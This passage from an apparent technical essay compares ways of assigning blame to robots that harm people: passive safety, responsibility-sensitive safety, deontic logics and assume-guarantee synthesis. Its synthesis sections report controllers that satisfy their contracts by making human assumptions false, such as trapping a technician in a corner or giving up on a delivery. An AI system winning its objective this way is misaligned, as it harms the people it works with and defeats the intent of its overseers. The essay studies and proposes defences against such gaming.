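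A robot that never moves is safe but useless, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove *liveness* results, which show that a robot can reach its goal. On a straight lane without obstacles, a robot using their controller can reach a waypoint and never overshoots it. Another theorem shows that it can arrive by a deadline, if the deadline is long enough. For example, suppose the robot starts from rest, 10 m short of the target area, and approaches at 1 m/s. It needs 1 s to reach that speed, 10 s to cover the distance, 0.5 s to brake and 0.1 s to react, so it can meet any deadline longer than 11.6 s.

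Another theorem covers an intersection where a moving obstacle crosses the robot's path. The robot can get across under plain passive safety if the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed. Otherwise, the obstacle could stop in the intersection and block it forever.

They prove no liveness result for passive friendly safety, and the intersection theorem would be awkward to extend. It assumes that the other party never stops, whereas passive friendly safety relies on the other party being able to stop, and we can't assume both about the same person. The friendly robot therefore provably leaves people room to avoid it, but there is no comparable proof that it ever gets past them.

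### Stopping in a crowd

The extra room is hardest to find in a crowd. With one person per 4 m², an average of two or three people would be standing within the distance the example robot needs to set off from rest. Mitsch and colleagues allow the bounds to change with the situation. If nobody nearby moves faster than 0.5 m/s, the required distance falls from 1.55 m to 0.40 m, but this shorter distance is reliable only if nobody suddenly speeds up.

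Some specialists doubt that stopping is the right response. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021), in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, argue that contact in dense crowds is unavoidable and may even be desirable, because it lets the robot move with the flow. Both the first and the second view forbid such contact, because the robot would be moving while it touched people.

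They illustrate the drawback of stopping with an invented scene at an airport. A humanoid robot carries the luggage of a wheelchair user who is hurrying to a gate, and it has to stay within two metres of the wheelchair. When some teenagers come up to touch the robot, it stops to avoid hurting them and loses the wheelchair, and the traveller misses the plane. Because the scene is invented, it isn't evidence of how often this trade-off arises.

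A stopped robot is also an obstacle. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot's presence alone changes the flow of pedestrians and forces individuals off their paths. This adds to congestion and to the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot surrounded by people finds no acceptable way forward and stays put. The paper's method therefore chooses paths partly by how far each one would push people aside.

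Passive friendly safety does not count such effects, because it covers only the robot and one other party at a time. Suppose two people walk in single file at 1.5 m/s, 0.6 m apart. The one in front sees the stopped robot and brakes in time. The one behind reacts half a second later, after walking another 0.75 m, and runs into the first. Neither touches the robot, which left all the room the rule requires.

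### People who were not going to hit the robot

Because of the same limitation, the robot complies with the rule in both of the remaining hospital cases. The visitor whose ankle the cart breaks has 5 m to avoid the robot, but she needs to avoid the cart. The porter in the storeroom has 2 m, which is more than enough room to stop, but stopping doesn't help someone who has to get out of a fire.

In the loading bay, the robot breaks this rule because it stops 0.5 m from the driver and the required gap is 1.3125 m. This is the first rule so far under which the robot is at fault for startling her. But the missing 0.8 m was meant to keep her from walking into the robot, and she was hurt by jumping away from it. If the engineer had used her actual speed instead of the worst case, and she had been standing still, the required gap would have been zero and the robot would have complied here too.

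## Third view: the party that broke a rule of conduct did the harm

Traffic law assigns liability for many collisions to the driver who broke a rule, regardless of who was moving or who had room to stop. For example, a driver who turns out of a parking lot and hits passing traffic is normally liable, because drivers entering a street must give way. The third view extends this to robots. Each party has duties set in advance, and a party that gets into a collision by breaking its duty has done the harm.

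Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer (2014) argue for duties of this kind in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*. They point out that drivers rely on traffic rules all the time, and that without them everybody would have to slow down at every driveway. Two of the three also worked on the proofs of passive safety.

### Two crashes that look the same

Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer compare two rear-end crashes. In one, a car cuts in front of another, which runs into it. In the other, a driver falls asleep and runs into the car ahead. If in both crashes the rear car is moving at 20 m/s and the front car at 12 m/s when they touch, a record of that moment would be the same for both. Under passive safety, both cars are to blame in both crashes because both were moving. Most people would blame the front driver for the first crash and the rear driver for the second, but to do so they need to know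 what happened earlier. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer conclude that a robot's model has to keep a record of certain past situations.

On this view, a robot behaves correctly if it never causes a collision, even if it is sometimes involved in one. If every possible collision has exactly one guilty party, and each robot makes sure it is never that party, then no avoidable collision happens. The view's main attraction is that the robots can achieve this with each looking after only its own conduct.

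The duties must not contradict each other or be circular. If four robots reach a crossing of two corridors together and each has to wait for the one on its right, none of them can move.

A robot can also be at fault without touching anyone. Suppose the driver behind the car that cut in cannot brake in time, swerves into the next lane and hits a third car. The car that cut in is not involved in the collision, but Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer say it may still be to blame, which was not possible under any of the earlier rules.

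### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The best-known set of such duties comes from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They start from the observation that a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it. RSS therefore promises only that the car will not cause an accident. It rests on five common-sense rules:

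1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait to be given the right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

To turn the first rule into mathematics, they ask how far a car must stay behind the one in front. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. During that time it accelerates by at most A, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the safe distance is

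v_r·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes ρ = 0.3 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s² as typical values. For two cars that are both travelling at 20 m/s, they give the following distances.

| Part of the formula | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | rear car drives on during the response time | 6 m |
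| A·ρ²/2 | rear car gains speed meanwhile | 0.09 m |
| (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) | rear car brakes from 20.6 m/s | 53.05 m |
| −v_f²/(2B) | front car moves forward while braking | −25 m |
| Sum | | 34.14 m |

The last term is the main difference from the passive safety formula, which adds the other party's movement to the required distance because a person might walk straight at the robot. This formula subtracts the front car's movement, because the rear driver may assume that the front car keeps moving forward and brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If the front car might stop dead, the rear car would need 59.14 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally if drivers had to allow for that, and they want regulators to set the values.

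### From danger to blame

A situation becomes dangerous when the gap drops below the safe distance. The rear driver must then make a *proper response*. For the first 0.3 s, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more while the danger lasts, and if it has stopped, it must not set off again. If the cars collide, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible.

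The proof that this works takes the dangerous periods in order. No crash can happen outside a dangerous period. When one begins, the gap has only just stopped being safe, so a proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies to each later period.

A rule that covers cutting in also needs a safe sideways distance. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates the definitions for cars on a straight road. Two cars are in danger only when both the lengthwise and the sideways gap are too small, and the duty depends on which gap was still safe just before the danger began. The rear car must brake if it was the lengthwise gap, and the cars must stop moving towards each other sideways if it was the sideways gap.

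This distinguishes the two crashes. In the crash where the driver falls asleep, the cars are in the same lane and closing at 8 m/s. The safe distance at these speeds is 50.1 m, so the danger begins 6.3 s before the impact. The rear car should have been braking for the last 6 s but never did, so its driver is responsible. In the other crash, the front car swerves over from the next lane half a second before the impact. The lengthwise gap had been too small for several seconds, but this was harmless while the cars were in separate lanes. The danger begins with the swerve, and the driver who kept moving over is responsible.

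Hasuo separates two claims. The first, which is a theorem, is that a car that starts from a safe distance and responds properly will not hit the car in front. The second is that such a car has acted responsibly, meaning that it has kept to the five rules. Hasuo labels this a theorem too, but says that it is not one in a rigorous sense because nobody has formally defined the five rules. He argues informally that the first and fifth rules hold because there is no collision, and that the other three do not apply to two cars in one lane. That is convincing for such a simple scene, but in a more complicated one, people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a driver cut in "recklessly".

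### The rules in signal temporal logic

Passive friendly safety was awkward to express in STL because it concerns what another person could have done. The duties in RSS concern only what each car did, so a formula can check them on one trajectory. Let "danger" be the predicate that the lengthwise gap is below the safe distance, and let v and a be the speed and acceleration of the rear car. For two cars that stay in one lane, the proper response becomes:

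G (danger → a ≤ 2)

G (G≤0.3 danger → F=0.3 (a ≤ −4 or v = 0))

The arrow means "if … then", and F=0.3 means "exactly 0.3 s from now". The first formula limits acceleration during danger. The second requires that once danger has lasted 0.3 s, the car is braking at 4 m/s² or more or has stopped.

The sleeping driver satisfies the first formula and violates the second with a robustness of −4, because the car was not braking when it should have been braking at 4 m/s². Hasuo describes a different score, the margin by which a car keeps the safe distance. At the moment of impact this margin is −50.1 m in both crashes, including the one in which the rear driver did nothing wrong. The margin therefore measures danger, and we can assign blame only with the formulas about the response. To cover cutting in, those formulas must also include the sideways gap and which gap closed last.

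In 2019, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues published an STL encoding of RSS for monitoring automated vehicles. Researchers have kept building on this combination. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to describe the critical scenarios in a standard for testing automated driving. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites the 2019 encoding among its sources on traffic rules.

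Proving things about the rules is harder than monitoring them. In 2018, Roohi and colleagues reviewed nine automatic verification tools and found none that could express the problem, partly because blame depends on the past. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS do not collide in the lengthwise direction. The proof carries over to compiled code for testing simulated cars, and monitors derived from the model measure how well the simulation matches the model.

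The argument that crashes would stop if every car followed RSS works only if every crash has at least one responsible party. A car that follows RSS is by definition never responsible, but Roohi and colleagues leave open whether someone always is. They note that the original definitions assume each car has current data on the others' positions and speeds. With delays, two cars may calculate different start times for the danger. They also argue informally that cars applying the original formula to delayed readings will sometimes crash even though all of them follow the rules, in which case no one would be responsible.

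### Responsibility that depends on direction

Duties can also depend on where a party is looking. A robot with passive safety has to brake when somebody walks close behind it, even though driving on would take it away from them and braking makes it harder for them to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this problem with passive orientation safety, which does not hold the robot responsible for avoiding people outside its field of view.

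The robot checks who is visible when it chooses a new curve to drive along. It must keep its distance from everybody it can see and be able to stop before it leaves the area it can see, because somebody may be standing just outside.

The second duty limits how tightly the robot may turn. If its field of view is γ radians wide, a robot driving on a circle of radius r leaves the area in view after γ·r metres. In the worked example for passive safety, the robot needed 0.4075 m to react and brake from 1 m/s. At that speed, a robot with a 120° (2.09 radian) field of view must keep its turning radius to at least 0.19 m. With a 60° camera, the minimum is 0.39 m.

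Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera to verify that the controller keeps to these limits. The proof does not show that the division of responsibility is fair. They recommend this division for structured spaces, such as streets with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what it can see, but a visitor in a hospital corridor may not know that a robot's camera covers only 60°.

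Robots that drive side by side and look only straight ahead can also collide when their paths cross, because neither sees the other. According to Mitsch and colleagues, these collisions disappear if every agent takes responsibility for the full 180° in front of it. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer sketch a similar rule, under which an agent is to blame if it hits something that was in its zone of responsibility when it began to manoeuvre. But they show that this rule can fail when both agents make fast, sudden turns, because neither is to blame if neither was in the other's zone at the start.

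### Two agents acting at the same moment

The parties in the examples so far have to keep apart, but sometimes parties have to cooperate. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) describes two factory robots that must lift each package together and put it on a shelf. The paper uses a *deontic* logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Time passes in steps, and the record shows what each robot attempted at each step. A shared action succeeds only if both robots attempt it.

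Suppose the contract gives robot 0 the obligation to lift. The blame then falls as follows.

| Robot 0 attempts to lift | Robot 1 attempts to lift | To blame |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | nobody |
| no | yes | robot 0 |
| yes | no | robot 1 |
| no | no | robot 0 |

Robot 1 is to blame only if it fails to do its part while the other robot is trying to cooperate. Kharraz and colleagues call blame for such a failure passive, and blame for attempting something forbidden active. Both robots can be to blame at once if each neglects a different task. A contract can also fail with nobody to blame, for instance when it requires and forbids the same action at the same time. The fault then lies in the contract, and the people who wrote it should have noticed the conflict.

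Permissions are useful in the case of the blocked doorway. In this logic, a party with permission to do something has a right to do it, and if it tries and the other party does not let it, the other party is to blame. A hospital could give everybody in a room permission to leave through the door. The robot would then break the contract as soon as the porter tried to get out, even though it was standing still and never touched him. However, the logic covers only two parties, and its time steps are much coarser than a robot's continuous motion.

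### Fault without a test of causation

The main objection to the third view is that a robot can break a rule without causing an injury, or cause an injury without breaking a rule.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m apart, when the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead. The driver behind reacts after 0.4 s instead of the required 0.3 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². Even with a reaction time of 0.3 s, the driver would have needed 56 m to stop and would have hit the car at 13.0 m/s instead of 13.6 m/s. Under Roohi and colleagues' definition, a party is responsible if it departs from the rules at any point between the start of the danger and the crash. The rear driver is therefore responsible for a collision that the required response would not have prevented. The same problem arises with the factory robots. If neither tries to lift, robot 0 gets the blame, although the package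 would have stayed on the floor even if robot 0 had tried.

The opposite failure matters more for indirect harm. RSS makes a car responsible only for its own collisions with other vehicles. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that a driver who keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind keep braking too, until a third car hits the second. They also describe a driver who darts across two lanes and startles a neighbour into hitting somebody else. Under RSS, neither driver is responsible for the resulting collision.

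They turn the objection into a proof in a deontic logic built on the expression "an agent sees to it that something happens". An agent sees to an outcome if its action guarantees the outcome whatever the others do, and the outcome was not inevitable. In this logic, to refrain from something is to see to it that one does not do it, and refraining from refraining is the same as doing. RSS does not require a car to refrain from facilitating accidents between others, so on their reading it permits the car to facilitate them.

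The proof is valid, but it covers fewer cases than the examples suggest. A driver who brakes repeatedly does not guarantee a crash behind them, because the other drivers may keep their distance. The examples are persuasive even without the proof, and they apply directly to the hospital case. When the robot shoves the cart, the collision is between the cart and the visitor, so a rule that compares the robot with each other party in turn does not cover it.

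Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose these pairwise calculations deliberately. Their car works out separately how hard it must brake for each nearby vehicle, then follows the strictest requirement. If it also had a duty to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, and it would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computing. The two main sources for this view therefore disagree about who is responsible when a car cuts in and makes another driver swerve into a third car. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer are willing to blame the driver who cut in, whereas under RSS the driver who swerved is responsible.

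The reply to the whole objection is that a robot can check rules while it is moving. Hasuo stresses that the safety condition in RSS depends only on present quantities, such as the current gap and speeds. A controller can therefore use it as a shield, switching to the proper response when the condition is about to fail and back to normal driving once the gap is safe again. A test of causation would have to compare what happened with what would have happened under some other conduct, and the proper response is an obvious choice for that comparison.

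This is a good reason to give robots rules of conduct, but a weaker reason to treat the breach of a rule as proof that the robot did the harm, because an investigator has time after an accident to ask whether the breach made any difference.

### Corridors and kitchens

Much of the content of RSS comes from roads. To decide which car is behind and which is beside, it first converts every position into a distance along the lane and a distance across it, even on bends. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cover junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, but their mathematics is an interpretation of a traffic code, and a kitchen has none. If a cook and a robot both turn towards the stove, neither is behind the other.

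One way to supply rules is to give the building some of the structure of a road. In RSS, when two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. A hospital could copy this by painting a line down the middle of each corridor. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer suggest assigning each robot its own part of the floor, or letting robots cross into each other's areas for a limited time. That is practical for robots in a warehouse, but less practical in a kitchen, where the cook and the robot both need the stove.

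Priority rules are another option, but they are easy to get wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that traffic can come to a standstill if the rule only forbids taking the right of way, so the group also needs a duty to give it to somebody. Under one natural wording, a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop has the absurd duty to make everybody else give way, which is beyond its control. A porter who cannot stop a heavy bed on a slope would be in the same position. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead require that an agent not proceed unless it has been given the right of way.

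Under this view, a hospital can assign blame only for the dangers its rule-writers thought of. The nurse who walks into the standing robot has broken the first rule of RSS, if it applies to pedestrians. The robot that comes fast round a corner in the loading bay has broken the fourth rule, which covers places with a limited view, although Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave that rule out of their formal version because they find it too vague. RSS has no rule for the cart or the doorway, so the hospital would have to add rules against pushing things the robot cannot stop and against waiting in a room's only exit.

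## Fourth view: the robot answers for harm only while its assumptions about people hold

The proof of passive safety holds only if nobody moves faster than some top speed V, and the following distance in RSS is safe only if the car in front brakes no harder than 8 m/s². The fourth view makes such conditions part of the rule. An engineer writes down conditions on people and surroundings, called *environment assumptions*, and promises that the robot will do no harm while they hold. If the engineer assumed a top speed of 1.5 m/s and a visitor runs at the robot at 3 m/s, the promise no longer applies and the robot does not answer for the collision.

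### A game against everyone else

Engineers can build a controller for such a promise automatically with *reactive synthesis*, which treats the robot's operation as a game between the robot and its environment, including everybody nearby. In each round the environment moves first, as when a person steps into a doorway or a tray slips out of the gripper, and the robot sees this and responds. The game never ends, and the robot wins if the complete record of moves satisfies a formula the engineer wrote beforehand. If some strategy wins against everything the environment can do, the formula is *realizable*, and that strategy becomes the controller.

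The formula usually has the form

assumptions → guarantees

and engineers call it an assume-guarantee contract. They write both sides in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds and uses yes-or-no facts, such as "the porter is in the doorway", instead of distances.

Synthesis from the full logic is extremely slow. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) note in *Realizability Is Not Enough* that the effort is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of size n. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion, while ordinary exponential growth, 2ⁿ, would give 32. Roboticists therefore often use a fragment of the logic called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", in which each side of the contract has three parts.

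| Part | Assumption about people (example) | Guarantee by the robot (example) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The porter starts outside the lift lobby | The robot starts at its charging dock |
| Safety, at every step | The porter moves at most one floor tile per step | The robot never enters an occupied tile |
| Recurring | The porter leaves the doorway again and again | The robot visits the pharmacy again and again |

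A recurring part has the form G F p, "always eventually p". It means that p keeps happening forever, however long the gaps.

GR(1) is manageable because most of the contract only sets up the game. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) explain in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* that the initial parts set the starting states, the safety parts set the legal moves, and only the recurring parts determine who wins. A program finds the states from which the robot can win by running three nested loops, each of which adds states to a set or removes them until the set stops changing. The running time grows with the square of the number of states. But the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact the engineer adds, so 20 facts give about a million states.

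### Why a robot needs assumptions

Every robot that works near people relies on them to behave in certain ways. If a porter may stand in the only doorway forever, no controller can guarantee that the robot will reach the pharmacy. Without an assumption about the porter, the contract is unrealizable, and the engineer gets no controller. Guaranteeing safety also requires an assumption about people, since a person can always catch a slower robot.

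A contract puts that reliance in writing, so the hospital can read that the robot needs porters to keep clearing the doorway and ask whether they will. It can then train them, widen the doorway or reject the robot. After an injury, an investigator can check whether people broke a safety assumption before the robot broke a safety guarantee. The view also works in places without a traffic code, where the third view's rules of conduct were hard to apply. For example, an engineer can assume that the cook sometimes leaves the stove.

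The nurse who walks into the standing robot is an easy case. If the contract assumes that nobody walks into a robot that has been standing still for ten seconds, he broke that assumption, and the robot did not cause him to.

### Winning by making the assumption false

An implication is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false, so the robot wins if it keeps its guarantees or if an assumption fails. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

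Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a synthesis program doing the same thing in a maze three cells wide and two cells high. Walls separate the two rows on the left and on the right, so the only connection is through the middle. The robot starts at the lower right and has to visit the upper left and the lower right again and again. An obstacle, which is another robot, starts at the lower left. Each can move one cell at a time, into a free cell, and the obstacle moves first.

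If the obstacle stayed in the middle forever, the robot could never get through. The specification by Majumdar and co-authors therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps returning to both the lower left and the upper right, so it must repeatedly leave the middle.

A sensible robot would wait until the obstacle has gone up, enter the lower middle cell, wait again until the obstacle reaches the upper right, and then drive to the upper left. Both would return the same way. Instead, a widely used synthesis program called slugs produced this strategy:

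1. If the obstacle enters the middle, the robot waits until it has moved on to the upper row.
2. The robot then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, so the assumption is false.
3. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot drives into the middle and stays there forever, which also makes the assumption false.

The robot never reaches the upper left, yet it satisfies the contract. Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

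Suppose the obstacle is now a person, a technician who shares a supply room with the hospital robot. The robot must repeatedly unload trays at a bench, but only while nobody is in the work area, and it must never enter the space she occupies. The engineer assumes that she repeatedly fetches instruments from a shelf in the corner and repeatedly leaves the work area.

One winning controller parks beside the bench, waits for the technician to leave and then unloads. Another waits until she is at the shelf and stops in the only gap that leads out of the corner. She cannot leave, so the work area is never clear again. This makes the assumption false, so the robot no longer has to unload anything. It also complies with the first and second views, because it is standing still, has not touched her and left her room to stop. On a literal reading of the contract, the technician is the one who failed,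 because she did not clear the area.

### A delivery robot that stopped trying

Conner and colleagues found the same defect in controllers for more realistic tasks. They used slugs to build supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action after the previous one succeeds or fails. They compared several ways of writing the contract in six settings, including two versions of a coffee machine, a drone, and a simulated robot that brings bread and butter to a dining table.

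Actions can fail, and no controller can finish its task if every attempt fails. One version of the contract therefore assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed. For each unfinished action, the program raises a flag that stays up until the action succeeds. The contract assumes that, again and again, either the flag is down or the action succeeds. But the robot decides whether to try again. If it gives up after a failure, the flag stays up and the action can never succeed, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to finish.

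One controller for the table-setting robot satisfied its contract, which was realizable, but three of the controller's states formed a loop with no way out. Once in that loop, the robot would keep trying to put items down, never drive anywhere again and never complete the delivery.

Another version of the contract makes no assumption about success, and counts the robot's recurring goal as met if its actions keep failing. Without the flags, this version produced a working controller in all six settings, under both of the encodings Conner and colleagues tried. No other version did so within their time limits. The robot has no recurring assumption to falsify, but its guarantee is weaker, because it is certain to reach its goal only if the failures eventually stop.

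They also run two checks. Before synthesis, a program replaces the robot's goal with an impossible one and tests whether the robot can still win. If it can, it must do so by making an assumption false. This check flagged 2 of 17 coffee-machine contracts, but both resulting controllers worked properly, so a flag shows that the robot could make an assumption false, not necessarily that the controller is bad. After synthesis, another program searches the finished controller for loops from which the robot cannot reach its goal. It found the loop in the table-setting robot's controller. The team's software will not install a controller that fails this search. The largest controller in the study had only 677 states, so the search takes little compute. Conner and colleagues point out that it would not catch every controller that makes an assumption impossible to keep.

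The "environment" in these experiments was mostly the robot's own unreliable actions. The results are good evidence that a plausible contract can produce a controller of this kind, but they don't show how often a robot would trap a person.

### Strict semantics

Under the plain implication, the robot may break a guarantee now if an assumption fails later. It could run the technician over, because she would then never clear the work area and the assumption that she does would fail. Bloem and colleagues explain that GR(1) synthesis already uses a stricter reading, under which the robot must keep its safety guarantees for as long as people keep their safety assumptions, whatever happens to the recurring assumptions later. This rules out running her over and requires no extra computation.

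The strict reading does not rule out pinning her in the corner, because a robot that stands in the gap breaks no safety guarantee. According to Conner and colleagues, the synthesis tool slugs uses this reading, and it still produced the strategy in the maze.

Bloem and colleagues show how limited the protection is with a system that answers requests. The environment has to keep making requests, but it may not repeat one until the system has granted it. If the system never grants anything, it stops the environment from making more requests and so from meeting its assumption. The strict reading rules this out when the system must grant each request *in the next step*, because the system breaks its own rule first, but not when it must grant each request *eventually*, because it doesn't break that rule at any particular step.

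### Best-effort and assumption-preserving systems

Other definitions, which Bloem and colleagues report from earlier work, concern what a system makes impossible. An *assumption-preserving* system never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumptions. A *best-effort* system may prevent this, but only if no other system that achieves the guarantees could have kept it possible at that point.

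A robot that pins the technician fails both definitions, because it could have parked beside the bench, done its job and let her out. The definitions give different results if, for example, every robot in the hospital has to stop where it is when a fire alarm sounds, and stay there. If the alarm sounds while the robot is in the gap, every controller that keeps this guarantee traps the technician, so a best-effort system is allowed to trap her. An assumption-preserving system is not, so it would have to stay out of the gap whenever she is in the corner.

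The stronger definition is safer for her, but it may leave the engineer without a controller. One way to ensure that the definition is met is to swap the roles in the game and check that people can keep the assumptions whatever the robot does. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The supply room fails it because some robot could always block the gap. To pass, the hospital would have to open a second way out of the corner, even if the robot it bought would never block the first.

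### Non-conflicting synthesis

Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis algorithm instead of the room. They require a *non-conflicting* strategy, meaning that at every point in the game the environment can still continue in some way that satisfies the recurring assumptions about it. This rules out pinning the technician, and in the maze their algorithm finds the sensible strategy. The algorithm uses four nested loops instead of three, but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

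The requirement cannot be written as another condition on the robot's trajectory because, like passive friendly safety, it depends on what the technician could have done. Suppose the robot stands in the gap while she reads labels at the shelf for the rest of the recording. One controller would have moved the robot aside if she had walked towards the gap, and another would not. Only the first controller is non-conflicting, but both produce the same recording, so an engineer has to examine the controller as well as the recording.

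However, the requirement has no deadline. A controller that lets the technician out after 10,000 steps is non-conflicting, even though that could be too late in a fire. The requirement also protects only what the contract assumes. If the engineer had not needed her to clear the work area, the algorithm would not have to keep the gap open, so preventing blocked exits of that kind requires a separate rule.

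### Weaker assumptions

An engineer can also misuse a contract by assuming too much about people. A contract that assumes the corridor is always empty excuses the robot for every collision with a person there. The obvious remedy is to assume as little as possible, and Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, tried to compute the weakest assumption that makes a contract realizable. They also require that the environment, in this case the people, can satisfy the assumption whatever the robot does, so the assumption restricts only the people.

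Their main example comes from hardware design, but it fits a robot with a pause button. Suppose the robot has to serve every request eventually, but may not serve anyone in the step after somebody presses the button. If somebody holds the button down forever, the robot cannot do its job. If the engineer assumes that nobody ever presses the button, the resulting controller would ignore the button. Assuming that people release the button again and again is better, though it restricts them even when nobody has made a request. It is better still to assume that, after each request, people eventually release the button unless the robot has already served the request.

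Chatterjee and colleagues found infinitely many workable assumptions between two of their candidates and showed that some contracts have no single weakest assumption. Their algorithm forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then requires the environment to make certain other moves repeatedly if it keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of these required moves is NP-hard, which means no known fast method always works, so they settle for a set from which nothing can be dropped.

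This prevents the engineer from demanding more of people than the robot needs, but the algorithm only counts forbidden moves. Forbidding the technician to use the fire exit may count the same as forbidding her to lean on the bench, so a person still has to check the result.

### What the robot does after people break an assumption

A contract also doesn't specify what a system must do after an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that works correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system has already met its contract, so it may stop serving any planes at all. A reasonable system would serve as many as it could. One partial remedy is *k-resilience*, which requires a system to keep its guarantees despite up to k broken safety assumptions, as long as it then has enough time without further violations to recover.

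Meng and Kress-Gazit let the robot revise its contract while it works. A monitor checks the safety assumptions after every step. If one fails, the program stops the current action and rewrites the assumption to allow what just happened. It then searches for a new controller and, if there is none, for new skills that would make one possible. They tested this on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to carry a cup between two tables. The researchers broke three assumptions during one run.

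| What happened | Rewriting the assumption | Finding new skills | Building the new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot meant to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone appeared in the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time. This treatment of a broken assumption is fairer than excusing the robot, because afterwards the robot has to cope with the behaviour that broke the assumption. But the program allows only the exact change that occurred. If the cone made the same move while the cup was on a different table, that would count as a new violation.

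The method was too slow for large workplaces. In *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model from OpenAI proposes the new skills and a synthesis program checks them. If a proposal fails, the program returns the rule that the proposal would break or the goal it would miss, and the model tries again, up to five times. The team tested 12 violations in four simulated workplaces, three times each, and INPROVF repaired the violation in 35 of the 36 runs. Without the feedback, the success rate fell from 97% to 72%.

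In the smallest workplace, a repair took 92 s on average, against 144 s for the 2024 method. In the three larger ones, the older method never finished within its limit of 3,000 s. The team let it run past the limit on one problem, and the computer ran out of memory after more than five hours. Two of the violations involved people. In one, a patient entered an emergency room unexpectedly, and the robots had to visit it. In the other, a patient appeared in an operating room, and the robots had to patrol other operating rooms instead. The synthesis program checks every proposal from the language model and rejects any skill that would break the contract, at least if the model of the building is accurate.

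These methods let the robot continue its task after an assumption fails, but they do not protect anybody at the moment it fails. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 147 m in 92 s, so the robot still needs a shield that can stop it immediately. Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge that their method cannot help if the violation has already put the robot in a forbidden state, for instance because an obstacle has entered the robot's aisle. They leave assumptions about human behaviour to future work.

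### When the robot broke the assumption itself

The best reason to excuse a robot after an assumption fails is that no controller can protect people from everything they might do. That reason does not apply to the technician in the corner, because another controller would have unloaded the trays and let her out. Blame should therefore follow the definition of a best-effort system, so that a robot loses the excuse if it made the assumption false and another controller could have kept the guarantees without doing so.

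Under this test, the moving cart does not excuse the robot for the visitor's broken ankle. An engineer might well assume that carts stay where people leave them, just as Meng and Kress-Gazit assumed that the stone and the cone would not move. But the robot made that assumption false by shoving the cart, when it could have driven around it or waited.

The startled driver is a harder case. Suppose the contract for the loading bay assumes that nobody steps into the forklift lane, but the driver steps into it because the robot has just stopped half a metre from her. In the game she could have stood still, so the robot did not force her to break the assumption, and its controller could pass every test described above. But the tests check only whether a move was available to her. Kirschner and colleagues' experiment with the tablet quiz suggests that a startled person may not choose whether to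 jump.

An engineer who expects this can make the assumption conditional, so that people keep out of the forklift lane *unless* the robot has come within a metre of them. The robot would then have to allow for a jump whenever it comes that close. In a similar candidate assumption from Chatterjee and colleagues, every restriction on the environment lapses as soon as the system breaks one of its own rules. If nobody anticipated the problem, an investigator still has to find out whether the robot's sudden stop caused the driver to step back, and the contract gives no way to determine that.

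## Fifth view: the robot did the harm if its action was an actual cause

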